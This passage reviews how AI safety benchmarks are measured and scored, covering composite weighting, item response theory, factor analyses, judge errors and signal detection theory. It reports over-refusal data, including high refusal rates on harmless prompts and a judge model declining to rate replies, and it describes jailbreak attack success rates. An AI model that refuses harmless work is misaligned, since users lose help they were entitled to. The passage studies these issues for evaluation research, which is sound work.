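For seven benchmarks that use mean scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones. Apart from random variation, this keeps the order of the models on that test but shrinks the gaps between them, so it works like reducing the test's weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tests ranked models very differently, the worst combination of these changes reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests with mostly similar rankings, it reversed 12%. They conclude that a benchmark becomes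 more sensitive to trivial changes as its tests become more diverse.

These are worst cases, and the changes are trivial only if the size of a gap between scores carries no information. A gap between 0.40 and 0.98 on HarmBench carries some. Still, the trade-off is consistent with Wilks's result that weights matter little when tests are strongly correlated. A safety composite that covers different harms depends more on its weights, so its publisher has more reason to justify them.

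### Testing the formula

The OECD handbook recommends that publishers recalculate a composite under other defensible choices: leaving out components, filling in missing results differently, rescaling the scores, or changing the weights and the rule for combining them. *Uncertainty analysis* shows how much the results change overall, and *sensitivity analysis* shows which choice is responsible. Publishers can then report a range of ranks for each country or model instead of a single rank.

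Here are the six models under several rules:

| Rule | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.866 | 0.838 |
| Geometric mean | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.903 | 0.896 | 0.836 | 0.797 |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Win rate (a tie counts as half) | 80% | 68% | 60% | 46% | 28% | 18% |
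| Mean without HarmBench | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.948 |

The order changes little. The minimum rule swaps Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and leaving out HarmBench produces a tie at the top, but leaving out any other single test doesn't change the order. GPT-5 scores at least as high as Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4 on every test, so no set of non-negative weights could put it behind them.

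The distances between models are much less stable. Without HarmBench, the gap between first and last place shrinks from 0.144 to 0.035. Sampling error also matters when two models score close together. HarmBench has 321 prompts, and if each one counts as a pass or a fail, the difference between two models that score about 0.65 has a standard error of nearly 0.04. HarmBench's contribution to the difference between their means has a standard error one-fifth as large, or about 0.0075. This is almost as large as the 0.008 gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

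All these versions still use the same five tests. The OECD handbook warns that robustness doesn't make a composite sensible, and tells developers to consider what concept the available indicators would measure well. Replacing a test with a more realistic version can matter more than changing the formula. For example, the jailbreak text that Kaiyom and colleagues added to HarmBench lowered Claude 3 Haiku's score by 0.204 more than GPT-4o mini's. In a mean of five tests, that would move the two models by 0.041 relative to each other, larger than four of the five gaps between neighbouring models in the November 2025 table.

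## Do existing safety benchmarks measure one thing?

Some publishers now release safety results for each prompt as well as averages, so researchers can test whether a single trait could have produced them. In 2026, one team compared eight benchmarks, and another examined the prompts within HarmBench, the test that accounts for most of the differences in HELM Safety scores. Both found that a single trait could not explain the results. It is less clear how many traits there are, and whether they reflect only the models or also how evaluators marked the replies.

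### How item response theory works

An ordinary benchmark score counts every prompt equally. *Item response theory* (IRT), a standard method for admissions tests such as the GRE, estimates how hard and how informative each question is while also estimating each test-taker's ability. In the two-parameter version, known as the 2PL, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

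where θ is the model's latent ability, b is the prompt's *difficulty*, and a is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates models above that difficulty from models below it. The word "ability" comes from school exams. On a refusal test it only means a tendency to refuse, which takes no skill.

Suppose a request for a poison recipe, disguised as a scene in a novel, has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model with an ability of 0 refuses it 18% of the time, a model with an ability of 1 refuses it 50% of the time, and a model with an ability of 2 refuses it 82% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the rates would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so the prompt would be less useful for telling which model was stricter. This usefulness is measured by the prompt's *information*, a²P(1 − P), where a is the discrimination and P is the probability of refusal. For a model with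 an ability of 1, the information is 0.56 at a discrimination of 1.5 and 0.06 at a discrimination of 0.5. For a very strict model with an ability of 4, it is only 0.02 even at the higher discrimination, because the model almost always refuses, as models do on most prompts in a saturated test.

The 2PL is a reflective model for passes and failures, and its S-shaped curve suits scores that cannot exceed 100%. A simpler version, the Rasch model or 1PL, gives every prompt the same discrimination. The 3PL adds a minimum chance of passing, such as the chance of guessing right. Multidimensional versions give each AI model several abilities. To test whether a benchmark measures one thing, researchers can fit versions with one ability and with several, and compare how well they predict responses left out of the fitting.

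### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected replies from 192 chat models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. They removed prompts that no longer had usable answers or on which all the models performed the same, leaving 5,067. To compare benchmarks, they used the 134 models with a valid score on every remaining prompt.

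Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, and with fewer than 200, 2PL estimates can be unstable. For instance, if a prompt splits the models perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added statistical assumptions that pull extreme values back. To test this correction, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating prompts in one half, and estimated those prompts again in the other. On HarmBench, the prompts kept 76% of their apparent discrimination with the correction and 38% without it.

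The team fitted the 2PL to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They used factor analysis to look for a small number of latent variables that could reproduce the correlations between these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Capability benchmarks look much more uniform. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models.

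The team used two fit statistics to help choose the number of factors. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the correlations implied by a model are from the observed ones, and values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. The one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.32. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits than one in which the benchmarks are unrelated, and should exceed 0.95. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The RMSEA kept improving as the team added factors but never reached 0.06, which is a known problem with so few variables.

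The three factors group the benchmarks as follows:

| Factor | Benchmark | What it tests | How replies are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model as judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model as judge |
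| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity score (BLEURT-20) |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | String matching |

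Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two tests rank models very similarly. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so averaging the three scores cancels part of what they share. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm (0.65). Despite the near-zero correlation between strictness and truthfulness, two of the tests conflict, with abilities on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA correlating at −0.56.

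The number of factors remains open. Horn's parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in random data. One version of it kept three factors and another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to the prompts. Adding a second ability greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fitting. A third improved them by about half as much, and a fourth only slightly. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, was best with two abilities. They conclude that there are at least two abilities and use the third to describe further structure.

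Eight benchmarks provide little data for testing the third factor. They have 28 pairwise correlations, and a three-factor model fits these with 21 free parameters. Two of the factors also depend on just two benchmarks each, which is too few to determine their loadings without using correlations with the other benchmarks.

### Could the scoring have produced the factors?

The factors follow the scoring methods at least as closely as the subject matter. Do-Not-Answer contains requests that a responsible model should refuse, so by content it belongs with HarmBench rather than TruthfulQA. AdvBench also belongs with HarmBench by content, but it shares a factor with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark scored by string matching, which searches replies for set phrases. If some models word their refusals unusually, string matching could misread them on both tests and make the two sets of scores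 agree.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the loadings rather than validated constructs, and say in the blog version of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that they "eyeballed" the names. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would show how much of the grouping comes from differences in scoring.

Scoring methods are unlikely to fully explain how these benchmarks correlate. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench use different judges, yet their results agree almost perfectly. OR-Bench-Hard uses the same type of judge as HarmBench, but models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other, as expected if some models refuse more requests of every kind. A judge that mistakes certain replies for refusals could produce the same reversal, but only if it made many such mistakes, mainly with certain models.

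*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent check. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or gave unreliable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. The average correlation between two benchmarks' model rankings was 0.29 lower for benchmarks of the same safety concept than for benchmarks of the same capability. Within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative.

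Desai and colleagues also compared IRT models that gave each pair of benchmarks either one shared ability or two separate ones. They measured how well the models predicted results by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pass is given a higher chance of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.032 on average for pairs that test the same safety concept, and by 0.012 for pairs that test the same capability. This supports the view that safety tests measure several things, but it doesn't replicate the three factors, because Desai and colleagues did not run the same kind of factor analysis.

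Desai and colleagues' evidence on scoring is mixed. The correlation between gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske warned about this pattern, in which the measurement method affects scores more than the trait being measured. In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues used regression to predict how strongly any two tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal would correlate. Whether both or neither used a language model as judge was a strong predictor (a coefficient of 0.53), but whether they measured the same concept was not (−0.06).

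However, the regression can hardly separate the two explanations, because every test in it with a language-model judge is a refusal test, and only one refusal test, which is multiple-choice, has no such judge. The benchmarks with language-model judges may resemble each other because they share a type of judge or because they all ask models to refuse in their own words. The multiple-choice refusal test does rank models more like other multiple-choice tests, which suggests that format matters, but it is a single case. Desai and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced their default judge with a second language model, but they checked only four benchmarks and left out those with specialized judges.

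*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which examined safety ratings on many separate dimensions, also found that judges can matter as much as models. On one dimension, how admirable a model's behaviour was, the choice of judge accounted for at least as much of the variance as the choice of model.

### Inside HarmBench

Even a benchmark with a single set of judges can measure several traits at once. Stewart and Botter tested whether one tendency, which they call "harmful refusal", could explain the HarmBench results in HELM Safety. They used 81 models and counted a reply as a pass only if both of the leaderboard's judges gave it the top rating. Of the 398 usable prompts, 199 are direct harmful requests, which HarmBench calls "standard", 99 are "contextual" requests embedded in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

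Stewart and Botter hid a fifth of the responses, fitted IRT models to the rest, and used the models to predict the hidden responses. They did this for five different splits. They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual response. Lower is better. A log-loss of 0.322 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of e^(−0.322), or 72%.

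| IRT model | Abilities | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-dimensional model (3PL) | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory models, with no grouping of prompts | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Standard, contextual and copyright prompts | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven types of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-dimensional model beat the best one-dimensional model in all five splits. It did almost as well as the seven-dimensional model with far fewer parameters, so Stewart and Botter prefer it, though they don't claim that three is the true number of dimensions.

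A model with a single ability can still predict responses very well, even though it is measurably wrong. About 67% of all responses were passes, and predicting a 67% chance every time would give a log-loss of 0.63. A model with one ability, together with the properties of the prompts, cuts that to 0.322, and adding two more abilities lowers it only to 0.258. Stanford AIMS fitted a one-dimensional Rasch model to the same release of HELM's results and got an AUC of 0.924 on held-out responses.

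The study's one-dimensional 2PL model appears to have been fitted poorly. Its log-loss was 0.470, much worse than the Rasch model's 0.330, and the reported AIC values imply that it also fitted the training data worse. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so the best-fitting 2PL should match the training data at least as well. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this result, because among Rasch models alone, going from one ability to three lowered the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

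Copyright prompts seem to cause much of the separation. Ability on standard prompts correlates at 0.785 with ability on contextual prompts, while ability on copyright prompts correlates with the other two at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and Botter suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, rather than on whether it recognizes harm and declines.

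When Stewart and Botter left out the copyright prompts, a statistical model with separate abilities for standard and contextual prompts still predicted better than one with a single ability in all five splits, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. The typical probability assigned to the observed outcome rose by only about one percentage point. They take this as evidence of some remaining structure but not as proof of two distinct traits. For most practical purposes, the HarmBench prompts that don't involve copyright come close to measuring one thing.

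A quarter of HarmBench's prompts concern copyright, and HarmBench accounts for most of the differences between leading models' HELM Safety averages. Some of the differences that readers interpret as safety may therefore be differences in what the models memorized.

### Prompts that favour one developer's models

If HarmBench measured one ability, two models with the same ability would have the same chance of passing any given prompt, regardless of who built them. A prompt that breaks this rule shows *differential item functioning* (DIF). For example, a maths exam question about cricket scores might be harder for pupils who don't know the game, even if they are just as good at maths as those who do. A lower average for one group is not DIF, because the groups may differ in ability.

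Stewart and Botter compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They divided the models into three bands of similar ability and compared the two developers' odds of passing each prompt within each band. For example, if 8 of 10 models from one developer and 4 of 10 from the other pass a prompt, the odds are 8 to 2 and 4 to 6, and the odds ratio is (8/2) / (4/6) = 6. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the comparisons from all the bands into one ratio, which should be close to 1 if there is no differential item functioning (DIF).

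With 398 prompts, some large ratios will occur by chance. Stewart and Botter therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses without any DIF and flagged only prompts whose ratios exceeded the 95th percentile of the largest ratios from each set. They flagged 13 prompts when they matched models on one overall ability, and one when they matched them separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability. A second method, based on logistic regression, flagged 17 prompts with the overall ability and two with the separate abilities.

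One would expect this if the overall score mixes different abilities. Suppose one developer's models refuse more copyright requests, the other's refuse more direct requests, and both get the same total. Matching models on the total would make many prompts seem to favour one developer, and matching on the narrower scores would remove the effect.

However, narrower matching can also hide a real difference between developers. Stewart and Botter estimated copyright ability from the same prompts, so if Anthropic trained its models to handle copyright differently, the estimate would already include the effect of that training. They acknowledge this and say the fall in flags is consistent with a mixed score but doesn't establish the cause.

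The developer differences also shrink less than the fall from 13 to one suggests. With a looser cutoff that treats each prompt on its own, the number of flagged prompts falls from 94 to 50, but only about 20 would be expected by chance. When Stewart and Botter used seven types of harm instead, two cybercrime prompts remained flagged even at the strict cutoff. The groups are small too, with an average of seven OpenAI models and fewer than four Anthropic models per band.

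The same method found no strictly flagged prompts when it compared closed models with open-weight models. The closed models had a higher average pass rate (78% versus 51%), but no prompt favoured them by more than their estimated ability would predict.

### What a population of models can reveal

All these analyses treat models as independent, but many are closely related or even near copies of each other. Alibaba made 36 of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which also counts GPT-4o mini and its July 2024 version as separate models. When the team collected new responses from 16 of the models, two entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

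Such duplication makes results look more precise than they are. Suppose the 134 models in the factor analysis came in families of four, and scores within a family correlated at 0.7. The effective sample size would be

134 / (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 43

The contextual-harm factor depends on a correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC. The 95% interval for that correlation would run from 0.46 to 0.68 with 134 independent models, and from 0.34 to 0.75 with 43. Desai and colleagues account for dependence among related models by resampling whole model families when they calculate their intervals.

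Correlations found in a small sample of models can vanish when more models are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested models on agent-safety benchmarks, which examine systems that use software tools. They compared models' ability to recognize harmless agent activity with their safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models. When they left out one developer at a time, the 18-model correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

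Wang and colleagues also ran a parallel analysis, which retained no factors. A sample of 18 models is too small to show much about whether a common safety trait exists, but the models did rank differently on different benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 and the worst score for recognizing harmless activity.

The number of things a benchmark appears to measure can also depend on how finely an analyst divides the scores. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that its estimate of the number of dimensions can differ by a factor of two to four between single prompts and category averages, so each estimate applies only to the level of detail at which it was made.

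Even a perfect factor analysis would describe how models differ from each other, which may not be how any one of them works. Suppose some developers spend heavily on safety and train their models both to refuse harmful requests and to tell the truth, while others do neither. The two behaviours would correlate across models and form a single factor that reflected spending on safety, even if the behaviours relied on separate mechanisms inside each model.

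If every developer used the same method to make models refuse requests for nerve agents, and it always worked, a factor analysis would have no differences to find. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to remove prompts on which all the models performed the same, since those prompts contain no information about differences, but the results on them could still be among the most important for safety.

To learn about mechanisms, researchers would have to change one model and see which of its scores moved. For example, they could train it only to refuse direct requests and check whether it also became stricter about contextual ones. Stewart and Botter tested whether a single trait could account for the responses, but not whether it causes them, which Borsboom's account of validity also requires. They argue that the second test was unnecessary because a single trait had already failed the first.

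### Ranking models with a score that mixes traits

A score can rank models usefully without measuring a single trait. Stewart and Botter accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes. They object to using such a ranking to show that one model is safer than another in a particular respect.

Their factor correlations give a rough idea of how often the two would disagree. Suppose a score gives half its weight to ability on standard prompts and a quarter each to contextual and copyright ability, roughly the proportions of prompts in HarmBench. If the abilities are normally distributed with equal variances and measured without error, the score correlates at 0.93 with standard ability and 0.72 with copyright ability. For two randomly chosen models, the chance that the score puts them in the same order as the ability does is

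1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 88% for standard requests and 76% for copyright, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Someone choosing a model that will face mostly direct harmful requests could reasonably use the combined score. A publisher worried about copyright should use the copyright results instead.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) make a more practical case for a single ability in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They fitted a one-dimensional 2PL separately to six safety benchmarks. On each one, the estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as the ordinary scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97. This shows that IRT preserves the usual ranking, but it isn't evidence that safety is a single trait. In a Rasch model, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many prompts it passes, so with complete data the two rankings would match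 perfectly even if the prompts measured several unrelated things. The 2PL gives prompts different weights, but the two rankings will usually still be close. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that safety may have several dimensions.

The study mainly aimed to reduce the number of prompts needed for testing. Its method selects each new prompt based on a model's earlier answers. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six prompts per model produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the full benchmark. But on HarmBench, randomly chosen prompts did about as well, and on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with fewer prompts than the adaptive method.

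IRT can also spread out models with nearly identical scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Estimates at the top of that range are the least certain, because a model that passes 999 of 1,000 prompts differs from a perfect score by only one failure.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that short tests can also measure the dimensions separately. They built a fixed 25-prompt test for each of their three factors. On models not used to build the tests, the resulting rankings correlated with the full results at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 prompts gave correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped most with truthfulness. Publishing three scores instead of one would take only 75 prompts per model, although the tests would need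 to be recalibrated for new kinds of model.

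## What does a refusal rate add to a safety score?

Four of HELM Safety's five components mainly test whether a model declines the right requests, and half of the eight benchmarks studied by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues load on refusal strictness. The usual measure is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many studies report its opposite, the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Both rates depend on which requests an evaluator sends, how often they are sent and what counts as a refusal. These choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points even when the model stays the same.

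### Which requests to send

HELM Safety sends HarmBench's requests without the 16 attack methods used in the original evaluation. Stanford AIMS points out that the judges also differ, since the original uses a classifier built on Llama 2 13B. The original HarmBench score therefore measures how well a model resists attacks, while HELM Safety's measures how it responds to direct requests. A reader who compares HarmBench scores from the two sources could mistake this difference in measurement for a difference between models.

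Over-refusal rates depend at least as much on the prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) compared eight models on several sets of harmless requests that sound alarming. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

| Model | OR-Bench | XSTest | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5% | 13.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3% | 15.6% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7% | 7.2% | 18.3% |
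| Average of all eight | 6.2% | 12.1% | 40.7% |

The order changes as well as the level. Llama refuses slightly more than Claude on XSTest and far less on FalseReject.

Some refusal tests use prompts chosen because models refuse them. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept about 80,000 that a panel of three models judged safe. Their hard subset contains about 1,000 of these that at least three leading models had refused. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) similarly selected harmless prompts close to the boundary between answering and refusing, and refusal rates rose sharply. Such sets are good for separating cautious models from permissive ones, but a 40% refusal rate on them does not show how often ordinary users will be refused.

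Selection also magnifies labelling mistakes. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the candidate prompts were really harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the panel would also be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. A sensible model would refuse these prompts, so the hard subset needs its own check.

Some tests of harmful requests include prompts that aren't clearly harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts labelled as prohibited political activity, only one was clearly against OpenAI's policy to answer, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such prompts sensibly will look less safe than one that refuses them.

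### How many times to ask

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If the probability of a harmful answer is p on each try, the probability of at least one in K independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison that *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticizes. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first counted as successful if any of 392 replies to a request was harmful, while the second got only one reply per request. The two rates estimate different quantities, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

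The same paper tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests, 50 times each. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88% against this model with about as many tries, though that study used a different judge.

Two models with the same single-try failure rate can have very different failure rates after many tries. Suppose each gives harmful answers 1% of the time, but Model A has a 1% chance of failing on every prompt, while Model B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. After 100 tries per prompt, Model A will have failed at least once on about 63% of the prompts, and Model B on 1%. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, therefore suggests estimating the whole distribution of failure probabilities across prompts. The single-try rate better represents casual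 users, and the rate after many tries better represents patient attackers.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues that testing each request in only one standard wording understates how much a model's behaviour varies with the form of the request, including the language it is written in.

### What the judge counts

A reply can open with a disclaimer and then give everything the user asked for. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its judge to count such a reply as an answer. The over-refusal detector in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if its opening matches a stock refusal phrase, whatever follows. A model that often begins with a warning could therefore look helpful under the first rule and over-cautious under the second.

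Judges recognize refusals more easily than harmful answers. Cui and colleagues found that keyword matching differed from GPT-4's verdicts by only 1.2% and 2.4% for two models they checked on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, a similar phrase detector in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* missed most of the unsafe answers. Language models used as judges have the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 across models, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On one benchmark, one judge found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and the other in 1.12%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports that judges do worse on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit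 violence.

Judges sometimes pass unsafe replies and sometimes flag safe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and found that it had missed 3 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. In all 43, the model refused and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate, so the judge was penalizing models for explaining their refusals. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of replies could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a judge missed.

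*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies to HarmBench requests that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. Judges may be more accurate on ordinary replies, because this sample excluded the plain refusals that they classify easily. But the flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate. In one comparison, the attack that generated the most candidate replies seemed the most successful, but it was the least successful after a correction for false alarms. Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

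A judge's errors bias the rate in a predictable way. Let α be the true share of harmful replies, h the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. On average,

observed rate = hα + f(1 − α)

In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet the observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. Equal accuracy is therefore no guarantee of a fair comparison. If an evaluator knows h and f for each system, the formula can be turned round:

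α = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

This gives 0.5 for both. Estimating h and f takes a sample of human labels for every system, which few studies collect.

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers (h = 0.90) and 5% of harmless ones (f = 0.05), the observed rate of harmful answers is 5.9%. About 85% of the flagged answers are harmless.

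A model used as a judge sometimes refuses to rate replies. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge of another model's HarmBench replies, it gave usable ratings to only 72.8% of them, often because it refused to rate harmful text. Leaving out the unrated replies would have made the other model look safer. They chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges partly because neither refused.

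Finally, evaluators have to turn graded verdicts into a rate. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels, from outright refusal to full compliance, and the paper counts level 3, partial compliance with caveats, as harmful. A cut-off one level higher would lower every success rate. HELM Safety averages its judges' ratings instead, so a partly harmful reply can receive partial credit.

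### Strictness and judgement

Even with ideal prompts and a perfect judge, a refusal rate depends on both how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and how cautious it is when unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory's observer as one who "reports a signal whenever a scalar amount of evidence exceeds a threshold". For a chatbot, the evidence is how dangerous a request seems, and reporting a signal means refusing.

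Suppose the perceived danger of harmless requests follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that of harmful requests has the same spread but a mean of 2. The distance between the means, written d′, describes how well the model discriminates. If it refuses every request above a threshold t, then

share of harmful requests refused = Φ(2 − t)

share of harmless requests answered = Φ(t)

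where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. With the threshold midway, at t = 1, both shares are 84%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0, the model refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 50% of harmless ones. Its ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

This model can be scored with a composite of three harm tests and one over-refusal test, all equally weighted. The last column shows a composite with one test of each kind.

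| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Three harm tests, one over-refusal test | One test of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 0.45 | 94% | 67% | 0.873 | 0.807 |
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 0.858 | 0.739 |

The first composite rises from 0.841 to 0.858 when the threshold falls from 1 to 0. It peaks at a threshold of 0.45, where a slightly lower threshold would gain as much on the three harm tests as it would lose on the over-refusal test. In general, if harm tests outnumber over-refusal tests by m to 1, the best threshold is d′/2 − ln(m)/d′, so it becomes slightly stricter with each extra harm test. The effect of the threshold can outweigh real differences in judgement. A model with a d′ of 2.2 and a threshold of d′/2 would score 0.864, less than the model with the lower d′ scores at its best threshold.

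Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on who uses the model and how serious the harm is. If 1% of a million requests are harmful, moving the threshold from 1 to 0 stops about 1,400 harmful answers and causes about 338,000 needless refusals. That many refusals might be justified to prevent answers about nerve agents but unreasonable to prevent insulting jokes.

HELM Safety has a similar imbalance. A program that declines every request would score 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and Anthropic Red Team. On XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, it would score 0.44 if the judges gave no credit for needless refusals. Its mean on these four tests would be 0.86, above DeepSeek R1 (0.84) and Grok-4 (0.81) in the November 2025 figures. Adding BBQ would lower the five-test mean to 0.69, because a refusal picks none of the multiple-choice options. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter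 compares this to a medical test, which has to clear healthy patients as well as detect sick ones.

An evaluator who has both refusal rates can recover the two quantities. If H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z is the inverse of Φ, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The *criterion* c is the threshold measured from the midpoint, so a lower c means a stricter model. The first and last rows of the table both have d′ = 2, but c is 0 in the first and −1 in the last.

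*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied these formulas to 13 models, keeping the requests the same and varying the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation starts. The average c was 0.302 with instructions to refuse unsafe requests and 0.553 with instructions to answer directly, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. At a d′ of 2.3, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 72% to 80%, and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A safety score based only on the harmful requests would record this as an eight-point improvement.

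The models differed greatly in d′, so refusals contain information about a model's judgement if the test includes both harmful and harmless requests. The comparison is weakest for the three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested them on only 28 to 30 requests.

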